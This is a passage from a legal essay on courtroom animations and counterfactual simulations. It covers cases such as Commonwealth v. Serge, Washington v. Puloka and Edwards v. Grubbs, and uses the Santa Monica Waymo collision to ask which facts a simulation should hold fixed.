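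The greater worry with simulations is that Rule 901(b)(9) might set too low a standard. To authenticate a simulation, a party needs only enough evidence for jurors to find it accurate, whereas under Rule 702 the judge must find that the method is more likely than not reliable. A party without an expert might try to use the lower standard for a program's output, and the federal rules committee has drafted a new Rule 707 partly to prevent this.

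When the party offering a staged event presents it as a re-creation, courts also require its conditions to closely match those of the real event, a requirement usually called substantial similarity. A demonstration of a general principle, such as how people move inside a rolling car, needs less similarity. The concern, as a federal appeals court explained in *Fusco v. General Motors* (1993), is that jurors may not appreciate how small differences in the surrounding conditions can change the outcome.

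Courts apply the same reasoning to computer films, so a less realistic film can be easier to admit. Bourn and Webster describe *Altman v. Bobcat*, in which the plaintiffs used an animation to show how a person seated in a backhoe could touch the controls of its swing arm. The appeals court approved the animation because it did not resemble the accident closely enough for jurors to confuse the two.

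A counterfactual film cannot be substantially similar to the real event in every respect, because the expert has deliberately changed something. The sensible adaptation is to require a close match in everything the expert claims to have held fixed, and to tell jurors what the expert changed. A judge who also insisted on similarity in speed would exclude every film of the slower car, even those based on good calculations.

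### *Commonwealth v. Serge*

*Commonwealth v. Serge*, a 2006 Pennsylvania Supreme Court opinion in a murder case (reproduced by FindLaw), shows in unusual detail how an animation gets before a jury. In January 2001, Michael Serge shot his wife Jennifer three times in their home. He claimed that she had attacked him with a knife, and alternatively that he had been too drunk to form an intent to kill. The prosecution argued that Serge, a former lieutenant of detectives in the Scranton police, had used his experience to stage the scene by moving her body and placing a knife near it.

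The prosecution's fifteen-second animation showed the positions of the couple in their living room and the path of each bullet. The first shot hit Jennifer Serge in the lower back, and another went through her heart as she knelt. A knife appeared in the last scene but never in her hands. The animation had no sound, facial expressions, blood or lifelike movement.

Its content came from a pathologist and from a state trooper who had reconstructed the scene. The pathologist inferred from the bullet paths, the lack of soot or gunpowder, and a graze on her left cheek that she had been kneeling. The graze was consistent with a fall onto her glasses from 18 to 24 inches. The animator, Randy Matzkanin, built the room from police measurements and photographs and used his company's stock figures for the people. He then revised the film many times until it matched the two experts' opinions.

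After a pretrial hearing, the trial judge allowed the film on condition that the prosecution show that it fairly and accurately depicted the experts' testimony, leave out anything inflammatory, and disclose it to the defence in advance. Just before the jurors watched the film, the judge explained the difference between an animation and a simulation and said that this was an animation, offered only to illustrate the prosecution's version of events. "You should not confuse art with reality," the judge told them. The judge said the film was no different from a witness making a series of sketches and fanning the pages, and was only as good as the testimony and assumptions behind it. The jurors could accept or reject all or part of it. The judge repeated the warning at the end of the trial, and the jury convicted Serge of first-degree murder.

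On appeal, Serge objected to six details, including the kneeling, his own two-handed grip on the gun, and his "combat-style crouch". The Supreme Court said that no reconstruction can reproduce the exact position of every limb. Serge's lawyer had also been free to cross-examine the animator and the experts, and had done so to show jurors which details were arbitrary choices.

That answer is better for the kneeling, where the court pointed to specific evidence, than for the grip or the crouch, where it pointed to none. A man who crouches and holds a gun in both hands looks as though he means to kill, and Serge's intent was one of the main issues in dispute.

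The court upheld the conviction. It ruled that an animation is admissible if it is relevant, if the proponent authenticates it as a fair and accurate representation of the evidence it portrays, and if the danger of unfair prejudice does not outweigh its value as proof. Persuasive power alone is not a reason to exclude it. The court recommended but did not require cautionary instructions, and it allowed judges to consider whether a defendant could afford an animation of his own in response.

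The court did not rule on simulations and left open whether they would have to meet the *Frye* test. In a footnote, it described a simulation as a result that nobody can testify to from personal knowledge and that is not any individual's opinion. In the same footnote, it hoped that instructions would stop jurors from taking an animation for the product of "neutral infallible artificial intelligence". Justice Castille, who agreed with the outcome of the case, added that simulations are not neutral either, because people write the program, enter the data and interpret the output.

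### Animations that judges kept out

A court can exclude an animation because it departs from the testimony. In *Clark v. Cantrell* (2000), the South Carolina Supreme Court adopted a test much like the one in *Serge* and upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude an animation of a car crash because it did not fairly match the evidence.

Courts can also exclude an animation because it is vivid. In *Racz v. R.T. Merryman Trucking* (1994), a federal judge in Pennsylvania excluded the defence's animated reconstruction of an accident, citing the adage that seeing is believing. He thought that jurors who watched the expert's conclusion would more readily accept the data and assumptions behind it, and that the plaintiff would struggle to undo the impression by cross-examination. His reasoning is hard to reconcile with the later view in *Serge* that an animation's potency is no ground for excluding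 it. It seems especially apt for counterfactuals, in which the assumptions can determine the outcome and the film makes them hard to notice.

An animation's viewpoint can also affect whether a court admits it. Bourn and Webster describe *Dugle v. Norfolk Southern* (2010), in which a train hit a deputy sheriff's car at a crossing in Kentucky. The deputy's expert offered an animation of the collision from the deputy's viewpoint, supposedly just to illustrate an opinion about how the deputy had moved his head. The judge thought it looked enough like the accident that it had to meet the substantial similarity standard. She also feared that it would leave jurors with "an indelible impression" of what the deputy had seen, and she excluded it.

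Yet a federal court in Arkansas admitted a similar film in *Swift Transportation v. Angulo* (2012). The film showed the view over an injured driver's shoulder as a lorry came straight at him, with the Swift company's logo clearly visible. The driver could not give that testimony himself. The logo was based on reports from people who had arrived after the crash and heard him identify the lorry, but the film presented it as part of his own view of the road. Trial judges have wide discretion on these questions, so a party offering such evidence cannot safely predict the result from another court's ruling.

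Courts exclude some animations because no admissible testimony explains them. In *Insight Technology v. SureFire* (2007), a federal court in New Hampshire excluded an expert's explanation of some animations because the defendant had not disclosed it as expert opinion. Without that explanation, the court was left with "unauthenticated drawings of unidentified devices", so it excluded the animations too.

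### The rulings closest to AI

No reported decision appears to have ruled yet on a counterfactual simulation made by a learned model. The closest rulings concern other uses of software, and two of the best-known examples involved no dispute over admissibility.

*Washington v. Puloka* (2024) is the most useful of these cases, because the judge examined the AI method closely. The defendant faced three murder charges over a shooting that a bystander had filmed for about ten seconds on a phone. The original video was already in evidence, but the defence also wanted jurors to see a sharper version that its expert had made with an AI program from Topaz Labs. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, the prosecution's expert testified that the new version had 16 times as many pixels as the original, added information and altered shapes and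 colours.

The judge had to decide under *Frye* which scientists' acceptance mattered. He chose forensic video analysts, and found that they had not reviewed the method, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. He also excluded the video under Washington's versions of Rules 702 and 403. In his view, the program used opaque methods to represent the AI model's estimate of what should be shown, and the defence had not established that this was what happened. He feared "a time-consuming trial within a trial" about the model (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible*, 2024).

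The Puloka video showed a real event, and anyone could compare it with the original frame by frame. An invented detail would be harder to catch in a film of the slower car, because there is no original. But the ruling is no obstacle to a conventional crash program that engineers have tested and published on, and it does not bind other courts because it came from a trial judge.

In 2026, a federal appeals court included an AI-generated diagram in its opinion in *Edwards v. Grubbs*. Jerry Blasingame, a 65-year-old homeless man, had run from an Atlanta police officer and climbed over a guardrail. The officer fired a taser into his back, and he fell down a steep embankment, hit a concrete platform and became quadriplegic. Judge Jordan (2026), writing for the majority, included the diagram and two photographs of the slope in the account of the facts, and disclosed in a footnote that the diagram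 "was created with generative artificial intelligence".

The court used the diagram only to illustrate a slope of roughly 30 to 40 degrees and a distance of about 24 feet between the guardrail and the point of impact. It did not rule on whether such a diagram would be admissible. The opinion does not name the diagram's maker, and it cites the trial record for both photographs but not for the diagram. The trial took place in August 2022, before generative AI was in common use, so the jurors probably never saw the diagram. The court relied on the slope and distance when it let the verdict against the officer stand.

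Berman (2026), in *Example of a Proper Use of GenAI*, treats the diagram as an exhibit and suggests that the AI was important to the decision. Both claims look doubtful, because his record citation for the diagram appears to belong to the second photograph, and the passages he quotes depend on measurements that the court could have stated without a picture.

Even so, the diagram was not entirely neutral. In the court's March opinion, which it replaced in June and which appears in FindLaw's *Edwards v. Grubbs*, the diagram's caption describes the event as a "23ft 9 in Fall". Judge Newsom, who dissented on the officer's immunity from suit, saw a grassy hill in the photographs. He argued that Blasingame had gone from standing to lying down and then tumbled downhill, which was very different from falling off a wall. This mattered because the majority compared the case to an earlier one in which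 an officer had tased a man on top of an eight-foot wall. A diagram of a bare slope with a fall marked on it fits the majority's description better than Newsom's. But it has little in common with a counterfactual simulation, which would have to work out, for example, where Blasingame would have gone if the officer had not fired.

A Florida judge went further in 2024 by viewing a reconstruction in virtual reality, though apparently not one made with AI. The hearing, which Olmeda reports in *Virtual reality in the courtroom*, was for Miguel Albisu, a wedding-venue owner who had pulled a gun on guests at a reception. Albisu claimed self-defence, and his lawyer argued that the reconstruction would show better than the guests' own videos how he had perceived the situation. Judge Andrew Siegel allowed the demonstration over the prosecutor's objection, and he, the lawyers and Albisu put on headsets.

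The defence commissioned an artist to make the reconstruction, according to Gizmodo's *Florida Judge Allows VR Simulation of Alleged Crime to Be Submitted*. It depicted one man's account of what happened, so in legal terms it was closer to an animation than a simulation, the term Gizmodo uses. It raised the same concern as the deputy's view in *Dugle*, perhaps more strongly, since the viewer stands where the defendant stood. But Siegel was deciding whether to dismiss the charges before trial, so there were no jurors to mislead, and he did not promise to let a jury use the headsets.

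A sentencing hearing in Arizona in May 2025 came closer to a counterfactual, because it concerned what a dead man would have said. A jury had convicted Gabriel Horcasitas of manslaughter for shooting Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation. Pelkey's family played a video, openly introduced as AI, in which a likeness of him told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and spoke of forgiveness. The judge praised the video and imposed ten and a half years, a year more than the prosecution had requested.

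Pelkey's sister wrote the script based on her own opinion of what he would have said, and the AI supplied his face and voice. She could have read the same words aloud under her own name. The judge did not have to apply the reliability test, because the jury had already reached its verdict and the usual rules of evidence do not govern what a victim's family may tell a judge at sentencing. If a language model had written the words and a party had offered them at trial to prove what Pelkey would have chosen, no witness could have vouched for them as his sister could.

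Outside reconstruction, some courts have excluded AI evidence presented with expert testimony when the experts failed to verify the output or explain the method, according to Morvillo Abramowitz's *AI Takes the Stand*. Others, it reports, have admitted such evidence when the party offering it laid an adequate foundation. A learned model of a driver would presumably have to meet the same requirements.

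### When a generator fills in the details

The two-route scheme assumes that every important detail in a film comes from either a witness or a calculation, but a generative video model adds details that come from neither. Suppose an expert calculates that a car at 30 mph would have stopped two metres short of a pedestrian, and uses such a model to make a film of it. The speed and the stopping point come from the expert. The model generates other details from patterns in its training footage, including when the brake lights come on, whether the road is wet, and whether the pedestrian glances towards the car. Any of these could matter. A glance, for example, might persuade jurors that the pedestrian saw the car and stepped out anyway.

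Such an AI-generated film does not meet the standard for admitting animations, because it shows more than the expert testified to. It also fails the standard for simulations, because the program generates plausible images without calculating whether this pedestrian looked up.

The animation in *Serge* also contained arbitrary choices, which the court left to cross-examination. That worked reasonably well because Serge's lawyer could question the people who had made them, and he asked the animator about the measurements and the knife in the final scene. An expert who typed a prompt, however, can say only that the program added the glance, much as the defence expert in *Puloka* could not explain what his program had been trained on.

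A better reply is that the expert can check the film and regenerate it until it agrees with the testimony, as Matzkanin did when he revised his animation. For braking and distance, this may be enough if the expert reached the conclusion before seeing the film. But the expert may see a plausible film and adopt whatever it shows. An engineer also can't check where the film shows the pedestrian looking, because he has no expert opinion on that.

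The scheme works better if judges apply it to each disputed detail rather than to the whole film. The proponent would have to show that any detail from a witness fairly depicts the testimony, and that any detail calculated by a program passes the reliability test. A detail with neither source would have to be removed or shown too schematically to suggest an answer. The animation in *Serge* already treated faces this way by giving the figures no expressions, although the crouch would probably have failed. Judges already have the power to do this, but it would be slow with a photorealistic film, which contains far more detail than fifteen seconds of stock figures.

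An expert can also get a simulation admitted under the easier test for animations by running it privately, adopting its result as an opinion, and offering the film as an animation of that opinion. The court in *Serge* anticipated part of this problem. An animation does not itself have to meet the *Frye* test, but the opinion it illustrates must rest on generally accepted methods. If a learned model predicted when the driver would have braked, a judge should therefore test that model before letting the expert testify to its prediction, however the film is labeled.

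Courts could demand more of counterfactual films under the fair-depiction requirement than they have so far. A film that shows only the slower car stopping does not fairly depict testimony that it would have stopped 65 per cent of the time. A judge could require the proponent to show collisions as well, or at least to keep the percentage on screen throughout.

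## Which facts may a simulation hold fixed?

Someone has to choose which one fact a counterfactual simulation changes, and that choice alone can determine the result. In a dispute over a minor collision in California in January 2026, the two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about what the simulation should have held fixed.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 on the morning of Friday 23 January, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The most detailed public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. The empty car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school, turned left and headed north on 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign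 in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle on the side away from the Waymo car, went towards the front of that vehicle and hurried across the road behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The road was dry and the speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone beside the school had ended about 40 feet back.

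Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo's chief safety officer made a similar argument to a Senate committee in February, according to Medill on the Hill's *Tesla, Waymo execs testify in Senate's self-driving vehicles debate* (2026).

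Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thought this was the wrong comparison. He argued in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026) that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the risks of a school drop-off before any child appeared. He added in Axios' *Robot vs. human* that such a driver might have taken a different route. Riggs, a University of San Francisco academic, instead compared the car with worse drivers, pointing out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that many humans speed in school zones and that a faster car would have hit the girl much harder.

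The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 28 January. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby, which is Koopman's question. The agency also asked Waymo for every simulation related to the collision and the findings of each. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains the requests but not the answers, apparently because the answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the 14 mph figure.

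Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion about the cause. The recall query that NHTSA opened in November into 2,895 Waymo vehicles is separate and concerns school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). But the description of the scene has changed since January, when NHTSA wrote that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, drawing on video from the school and the car, instead describes a queue at a stop sign. A double-parked car outside a school is probably a stronger warning than a queued one that children are getting out.

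### What the 14 mph figure keeps the same

Waymo did not name the model it used. Koopman inferred that it was something like NIEON, Waymo's reference model of a driver who is always attentive, and Waymo's description fits. If he is right, the published papers on NIEON show what the calculation held fixed.

Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that NIEON applies only once a conflict has begun. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) likewise uses it only for emergencies that another road user starts. The simulated human in Santa Monica would therefore have been on the same street, in the same position and at the same 17 mph when the girl came into view, and would have differed only in how they responded.

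Kusano and colleagues defend the benchmark by arguing that being attentive and unimpaired is "the definition of reasonable human behavior when driving". Their main disagreement with Koopman is over this definition, because Koopman holds that a reasonable driver also slows down near a school.

Even NIEON, the model of an attentive human driver, can be adjusted. Its response time comes from a linear formula, and Kusano and colleagues explain that changing the formula's constant is much like choosing a different percentile of human drivers. Waymo sets a quicker benchmark for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. NIEON also has a small advantage over real people, because the program keeps whichever braking or swerving manoeuvre turns out best.

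A small difference in response time can greatly change the speed of impact. By a rough calculation, if the car and the human both brake at 8 m/s², the human hits the girl at 14 mph instead of 6 if they start braking about a quarter of a second later than the car. The company's announcement does not give the human's response time, so readers can't tell whether a slightly quicker human would have matched the car.

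Speed matters even more. The car lost seven-eighths of its kinetic energy by slowing from 17 to 6 mph, because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed. If it had been doing 15 mph and had braked equally hard, it would have stopped before reaching her, since 15² (225) is less than 17² − 6² (253).

The table extends the calculation to other drivers. It assumes that the girl appeared the same distance ahead of each car, that the human drivers took between half a second and a second to respond, and that every car braked at 8 m/s².

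| Comparison driver | Speed when the girl appeared | Speed at impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's car, as it drove | 17 mph | under 6 mph (reported) |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | about 14 mph (Waymo's figure) |
| Attentive human at the posted limit | 25 mph | 25 mph, before braking |
| Attentive human at the limit 40 feet back | 15 mph | 8 to 10 mph |
| Attentive human who has slowed further | 12 mph | stops in time |
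| Waymo's car at the limit 40 feet back | 15 mph | stops in time |

These figures are approximate because Waymo rounded its speeds and because brakes take a moment to reach full force. The physics is the same in every row, but the results range from no collision to an impact at 25 mph.

Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic and considers an objection to Koopman. After any crash, someone can say that a better driver would have been going more slowly, so if critics set the standard only afterwards, every driver who hits someone would fail it. Changing Lanes considers this objection fair in general but weak here, because the school, the crossing guard and the children were visible beforehand. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how slowly the car should have been going. The car was already 8 mph under the limit, though it may have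 slowed for the conditions or may have been picking up speed after its turn.

### Correct only the breach

Lawyers have a standard method for choosing which condition to change. David Robertson, a law professor at the University of Texas, set it out in *The Common Sense of Cause in Fact* (1997). The court identifies the injury and the wrongful conduct, imagines the same events with that conduct corrected just enough to be lawful, and asks whether the injury would still have happened. If a driver did 40 mph in a 30 mph zone, the simulated car does 30 rather than a safer 20, unless conditions made 20 the most the law allowed.

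In a well-known criminal case decided by Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 1957, a lorry driver had overtaken a cyclist with a gap of 75 centimetres, when he should have left at least a metre. The cyclist, who was very drunk, fell under the trailer and died. The evidence suggested that he would probably have swerved under the lorry even if the driver had left a proper gap. The court imagined a proper gap, kept the cyclist as drunk as he had been, and held that the driver was not guilty of causing the death. The legal scholar Claus Roxin later argued that it should be enough for guilt that the narrow gap increased the danger, but the courts have not adopted his view.

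In Santa Monica, Robertson's method would require each side to say what the car did wrong. If the complaint is that it reacted late, Waymo's comparison is the right one. If the complaint is that it was going too fast, someone has to determine the highest lawful speed, which may be below the posted limit because California's basic speed law also forbids driving faster than is reasonable or prudent in the conditions. The corrected car stops in time if a prudent driver would have gone no faster than 15 mph, but if 17 mph was prudent, there is no speeding to correct. The English driver outside the pubs lost his case because of this kind of finding.

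The method is less helpful when a wrong could be corrected in several ways. Suppose an unlicensed driver hits someone. The crash still happens if the court imagines him with a licence, but not if it imagines him at home. Courts generally imagine him with a licence, because the lack of one did not affect how he braked. A drunk driver is a harder case, since he could have been sober or stayed at home, and German courts have chosen a third possibility.

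### When does the clock start?

A car that had kept to the speed limit for its whole journey would have been somewhere else when the pedestrian stepped out. A court therefore has to decide the point in the simulation at which the driver starts keeping to the speed limit.

German courts begin the comparison at the "critical traffic situation", the moment when the driver could see concrete signs of imminent danger. The expert places the car where it really was at that moment, gives it the lawful speed and simulates what would have followed. The speeding counts as a cause if the car would have stopped in time or arrived late enough for the pedestrian to get clear. In civil cases, it can also count if the impact would have been much milder. But the claimant can't rely on the fact that a driver who had obeyed the limit from the start of the trip would have reached the scene later.

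Most stopping-distance calculations implicitly follow the same convention by placing the slower car as far from the pedestrian as the faster one.

American courts may answer this question differently. In *Channel v. Mills*, the Washington judges held it irrelevant that the two cars would have missed each other at the legal speed. The driver had 94 feet in which to react, which a car covers in about 1.3 seconds at his 51 mph and about 1.8 seconds at the legal 35. A German court would probably have counted the extra half-second in the family's favour if the cars would still have missed each other with the legal speed applied only from the start of those 94 feet.

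The German rule also leaves room to argue about when the danger became visible. German traffic law requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake around children, so the danger can count as visible once a driver sees children near a school, before any of them moves towards the road. In Santa Monica, starting from that earlier moment would let the simulated human slow down before the girl appeared, which Koopman's careful driver could not do if the simulation started when she emerged.

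Engineers have had the same difficulty. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), a paper about modelling road users, notes that real traffic often has no clear event from which to time a response, and favours starting from the first surprising evidence that a response is needed. But a driver who expects children to run out near a school is surprised less, and perhaps earlier, than one who has not noticed the school. So choosing the starting moment involves a judgment about what a good driver should expect.

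The German courts' rule for drunk drivers is more controversial. The Federal Court of Justice held in 1970 that the right comparison is with the same drunk driver going slowly enough to allow for his impaired reactions. Critics reply that the law forbids driving drunk at any speed, so the court should imagine a sober driver going at the drunk driver's actual speed.

Suppose a drunk driver is doing a lawful 50 km/h when a child runs out 10 metres ahead. The car covers that distance in 0.72 seconds. A sober driver who needed a full second to react would have hit the child at the same speed, so on the critics' view the alcohol made no difference. Under the rule, however, the drunk driver should have been going more slowly. At 40 km/h, for example, the car would have taken 0.90 seconds, and the child might have got clear in the extra 0.18 seconds. The rule can therefore make a drunk driver responsible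 for an accident that a sober one could not have prevented. The critics seem to have the better argument, at least if the purpose is to find out what the drinking caused.

### Coincidence of timing

An American case from 1899 shows why courts ignore the earlier part of a journey. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough*, a tram driver was exceeding the borough's speed limit of 8 mph in a violent storm when a tree fell on his tram. When he sued the borough over the tree, the borough replied that if he had kept to the limit, he would not have been under it when it fell. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court accepted that his speed had brought him there at that moment, but held that this was mere chance, because a slower tram might just as easily have been under the tree and a faster one might already have passed it.

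A useful test is whether repeating the same violation many times would make such accidents more common. Speeding does not make trees fall on trams more often. If anything, it makes this less common, because a fast tram spends less time under each tree. Speeding does, however, make drivers more likely to fail to stop in time for a child. Guido Calabresi, a law professor who later became a federal judge, proposed in 1975 that tort law should look for this kind of link in addition to but-for causation.

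The test rules out some tempting arguments in the Santa Monica dispute. If the Waymo car had waited two more seconds after dropping off its passenger, the girl would have crossed before it arrived. That satisfies the but-for test, but waiting longer at the kerb is not a safety precaution. An argument about speed can rely on the same kind of delay. Driving the previous 50 metres at 15 mph instead of 17 would have delayed the car by about 0.9 seconds, which might also have let her cross. Under *Berry*, that delay should not count, although the lower speed at the moment she appeared may. A film that started the slower car at the far end of the street would combine both effects, and viewers could not tell which had saved her.

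Timing can't always be dismissed as coincidence. Traffic lights exist to stop cars on conflicting paths from entering a junction at the same time, so when a driver runs a red light and hits someone, his presence at that moment is the danger the light was meant to prevent. A simulation of that case should hold the car at the line until the light turns green, even though the car would then reach the point of collision much later.

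### How others would have responded

Holding other people's behaviour fixed makes no sense if they would have reacted to the change. The best-known authority is a patent case, *Grain Processing v. American Maize-Products* (1999). The patent covered a type of maltodextrin, a food additive made from starch. American Maize sold an infringing version for years, and Grain Processing claimed the profits it would have made without those sales. But when American Maize finally had to stop, it developed a non-infringing process in two weeks, and its customers noticed no difference.

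The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that the imagined market had to include what American Maize would foreseeably have done instead of infringing. American Maize would have switched to the lawful process much earlier and kept its customers, so Grain Processing got a 3 per cent royalty and no lost profits.

The alternative had not been on sale during the period in question, so the court required American Maize to show that it could have produced it then. The company did so with evidence that it had the materials, equipment and know-how. Courts could require similar evidence for what simulated road users do. A party who says that the pedestrian would have stepped back, or that the following driver would have braked, should have to support that claim with evidence about people in that position.

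The imagined response must also be lawful. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor failed to attend a small boy who was struggling to breathe. Only a tube in his windpipe would have saved him, and she said she would not have inserted one even if she had come. The House of Lords accepted that answer only because a responsible body of doctors would have made the same decision. Without that condition, a doctor could escape liability for one breach by pleading another. Similarly, if a driver says he would have been texting anyway, the simulation should still assume he would have paid ordinary attention to the road.

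In Santa Monica, a simulation can probably hold the girl's path fixed for the second or so after she emerged, because she had little time to change it. She came from the car's left and was near its right headlight when it hit her, so she had already crossed most of its width. Under the table's assumptions, Waymo's hypothetical attentive human driver would have reached her about a fifth of a second sooner and struck her nearer the middle of the car, while a much slower car might have passed behind her. Holding her path fixed becomes unreliable if the simulation starts earlier, because a girl who saw a car crawling past the school might have waited for it or thought it slow enough to run in front of.

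### Matching the model to the claim

A simulation can be accurate and still model the wrong scenario. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), more than two million cable television subscribers in and around Philadelphia sought to sue Comcast as a group for overcharging them. They had four theories of how the company had suppressed competition, but the trial judge allowed only one to proceed as a group claim, that Comcast had deterred rivals from building competing networks. The subscribers' expert calculated damages of about $876 million by comparing actual prices with those in an imagined market free of all four kinds of alleged misconduct. He acknowledged that the model did not separate their effects.

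The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the subscribers could not use this model to proceed as a group, because a damages model had to measure only the harm attributable to the theory still in the case. The ruling concerned class actions, but the same logic applies to any counterfactual. If a judge dismisses the claim that a driver was speeding and leaves only the claim that he was on his phone, the simulation has to keep his actual speed and change only his attention.

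Waymo's 14 mph figure has a related defect because it addresses whether the car reacted too slowly, while NHTSA is asking whether the car drove cautiously enough before there was anything to react to. A court hearing a claim about speed could reasonably exclude the figure as irrelevant, even if it were correct. The same objection would apply if a claimant offered a film of a car at 12 mph to prove that the braking software was slow.

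### Luck

Philosophers have argued about whether an imagined world should keep the results of chance events in the real one. They often use an example that they attribute to Sidney Morgenbesser of Columbia University. Someone offers you a bet on a coin toss, you decline, and the coin lands heads. Most people agree that if you had bet on heads, you would have won. This assumes that the coin would still have landed heads, although even perfect knowledge of physics might not have let anyone predict that before the toss.

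The example is awkward for the most influential theory of counterfactuals, which David Lewis developed in the 1970s. On this theory, a statement about what would have happened is true if, among the possible worlds where the stated change occurs, it holds in those most similar to ours. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), Lewis ranked what matters for similarity. Avoiding large, widespread breaches of the laws of nature matters most, then matching real events perfectly over as much of space and time as possible, then avoiding small, local breaches. An approximate match matters little or not at all. Once you have placed the bet, the imagined world no longer matches ours perfectly, so a matching coin toss adds only approximate similarity. If that has no weight, a world where the coin lands tails is as similar to ours as one where it lands heads.

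In 2004, Jonathan Schaffer suggested a repair that holds fixed the facts that do not causally depend on the change. If you had bet differently, the coin would still have landed heads, because your bet does not affect the toss. Critics can call this circular, since it uses causation to explain the counterfactuals with which Lewis hoped to explain causation. The circularity needn't trouble a court, because an expert who runs a simulation has already made assumptions about what affects what.

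Lewis's ranking also explains an oddity in the German rule on when a simulation should start. The courts put the slower car where the real car was at that moment, even though a car can't change from 40 to 30 mph in an instant and one that had slowed down earlier would have been further back. This keeps the history up to that moment exactly as it was but requires a small breach of the laws of physics, which Lewis allowed and called a small miracle.

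A simulation uses random numbers to decide chance events. Suppose a learned model of pedestrians makes only one child in a thousand run out from behind a stopped car. If the program draws new random numbers after the expert lowers the car's speed, the child stays on the pavement in 999 runs out of 1,000. The slower car looks very safe, but it would look just as safe at the original speed. The program has estimated the danger of driving down that street, while the court wanted to know about the one time a child did run out. The expert has to keep the draw that sent the child into the road, which is part of what Pearl calls abduction.

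Reusing the program's random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws, may not keep unrelated events the same. If the slower car causes one extra draw, perhaps because another driver reacts to it, every later draw shifts by one, and people far from the crash may behave differently even though the slower car didn't affect them. Programmers can avoid this by giving each simulated person a separate sequence.

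It is harder to establish that an event was independent of the change. If the nail in *Clements*, the Canadian motorcycle case, would have fallen out of the tyre at that moment anyway, it is like Morgenbesser's coin, and a simulation of a slower, lighter motorcycle should include the deflating tyre. But speed and weight both put stress on a tyre, and might have helped to loosen the nail. An expert who keeps the puncture in the slower run assumes that they did not, which favours the husband. Leaving it out assumes the opposite, so an honest expert would run the simulation both ways.

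### Legal choices and disputed facts

Some of these choices are legal and others are factual. An expert can't settle the legal ones by calculation. The judge must decide whether to consider the whole journey or only the moments after danger appeared, whether mere delay counts, and whether to compare a drunk driver with a sober driver or a slower one. If these rulings could change the result, the expert needs them before running the simulation or must run it under each possible ruling.

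The court must also decide what a careful driver would have done, and in an American jury trial the jurors usually make that decision. They may conclude that a prudent driver outside the Santa Monica school would have driven at 20 mph, or at 10. An expert who simulates only 15 mph is guessing what they will conclude. The expert would help them more by showing the outcome at each plausible speed, including the speed at which the collision no longer happens.

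If witnesses disagree about a fact, such as whether the pedestrian was walking or running, the expert should run the simulation both ways. For uncertain measurements, such as the distance at which the child first became visible from the car, the expert should test a range of values. Fixing one value can decide the case for one side without anyone noticing. Waymo's study of fatal crashes in Chandler openly assumed that its own car had not run a disputed red light, but a similar assumption inside a crash program could easily be missed.

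The burden of proof determines who benefits from any remaining uncertainty, so the expert should disclose it. In the German cyclist case, doubt about whether a wider gap would have saved the man was enough to clear the driver of causing his death. In a civil claim decided on the balance of probabilities, the same doubt might only have reduced the claimant's chances.

One party also holds some of the evidence. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video of the Santa Monica collision, including what the girl was doing before she emerged. If the car's cameras could see part of her, or other children getting out of the queue, the time available to react might have begun earlier than Waymo assumed. A simulation that begins when she emerges does not need that footage, which benefits Waymo as the company that holds it.

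### How an expert should state the choices

An expert's report should state what the expert changed in the simulation, from what value to what value, and which alleged breach this corrects. It should give the moment at which the simulation first differs from the real events, and the position of everyone involved at that moment. For each important fact the expert kept, it should give the evidence for the fact and the reason to think the change would not have affected it. A report that describes its simulation only as showing "the same situation" with a different driver leaves out most of what the court needs.

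In the Santa Monica case, an expert for the girl's family might describe a simulation like this. It begins when the girl first becomes visible to the car, with the car at the position recorded in its log. The car is going 15 mph instead of 17, because the family's lawyers have asked the expert to assume that a prudent driver would have gone no faster. The girl follows the path shown on the video, since she had no time to react to the car. The car responds and brakes as it really did, and it stops before reaching her. It would also have stopped in time from any lower speed, but at anything much above 16 mph it would have hit her. If the court decides that 17 mph was a prudent speed, the simulation has no bearing on the case.

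Waymo's expert could use the same format to explain that the simulated human driver starts at 17 mph because the company denies that the car was going too fast. The expert could then give the simulated driver's response time and the percentile of drivers it represents. The judge could see that the two experts used the same physics but made different assumptions about the law.

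## How accurate are these reconstructions?

Two experts can agree on what to change in a simulation and what to hold fixed, and still get the wrong answer because the model is inaccurate. Nobody can check the slower car's run directly, so engineers have to argue that a model which correctly predicted real events is probably right about that run too.

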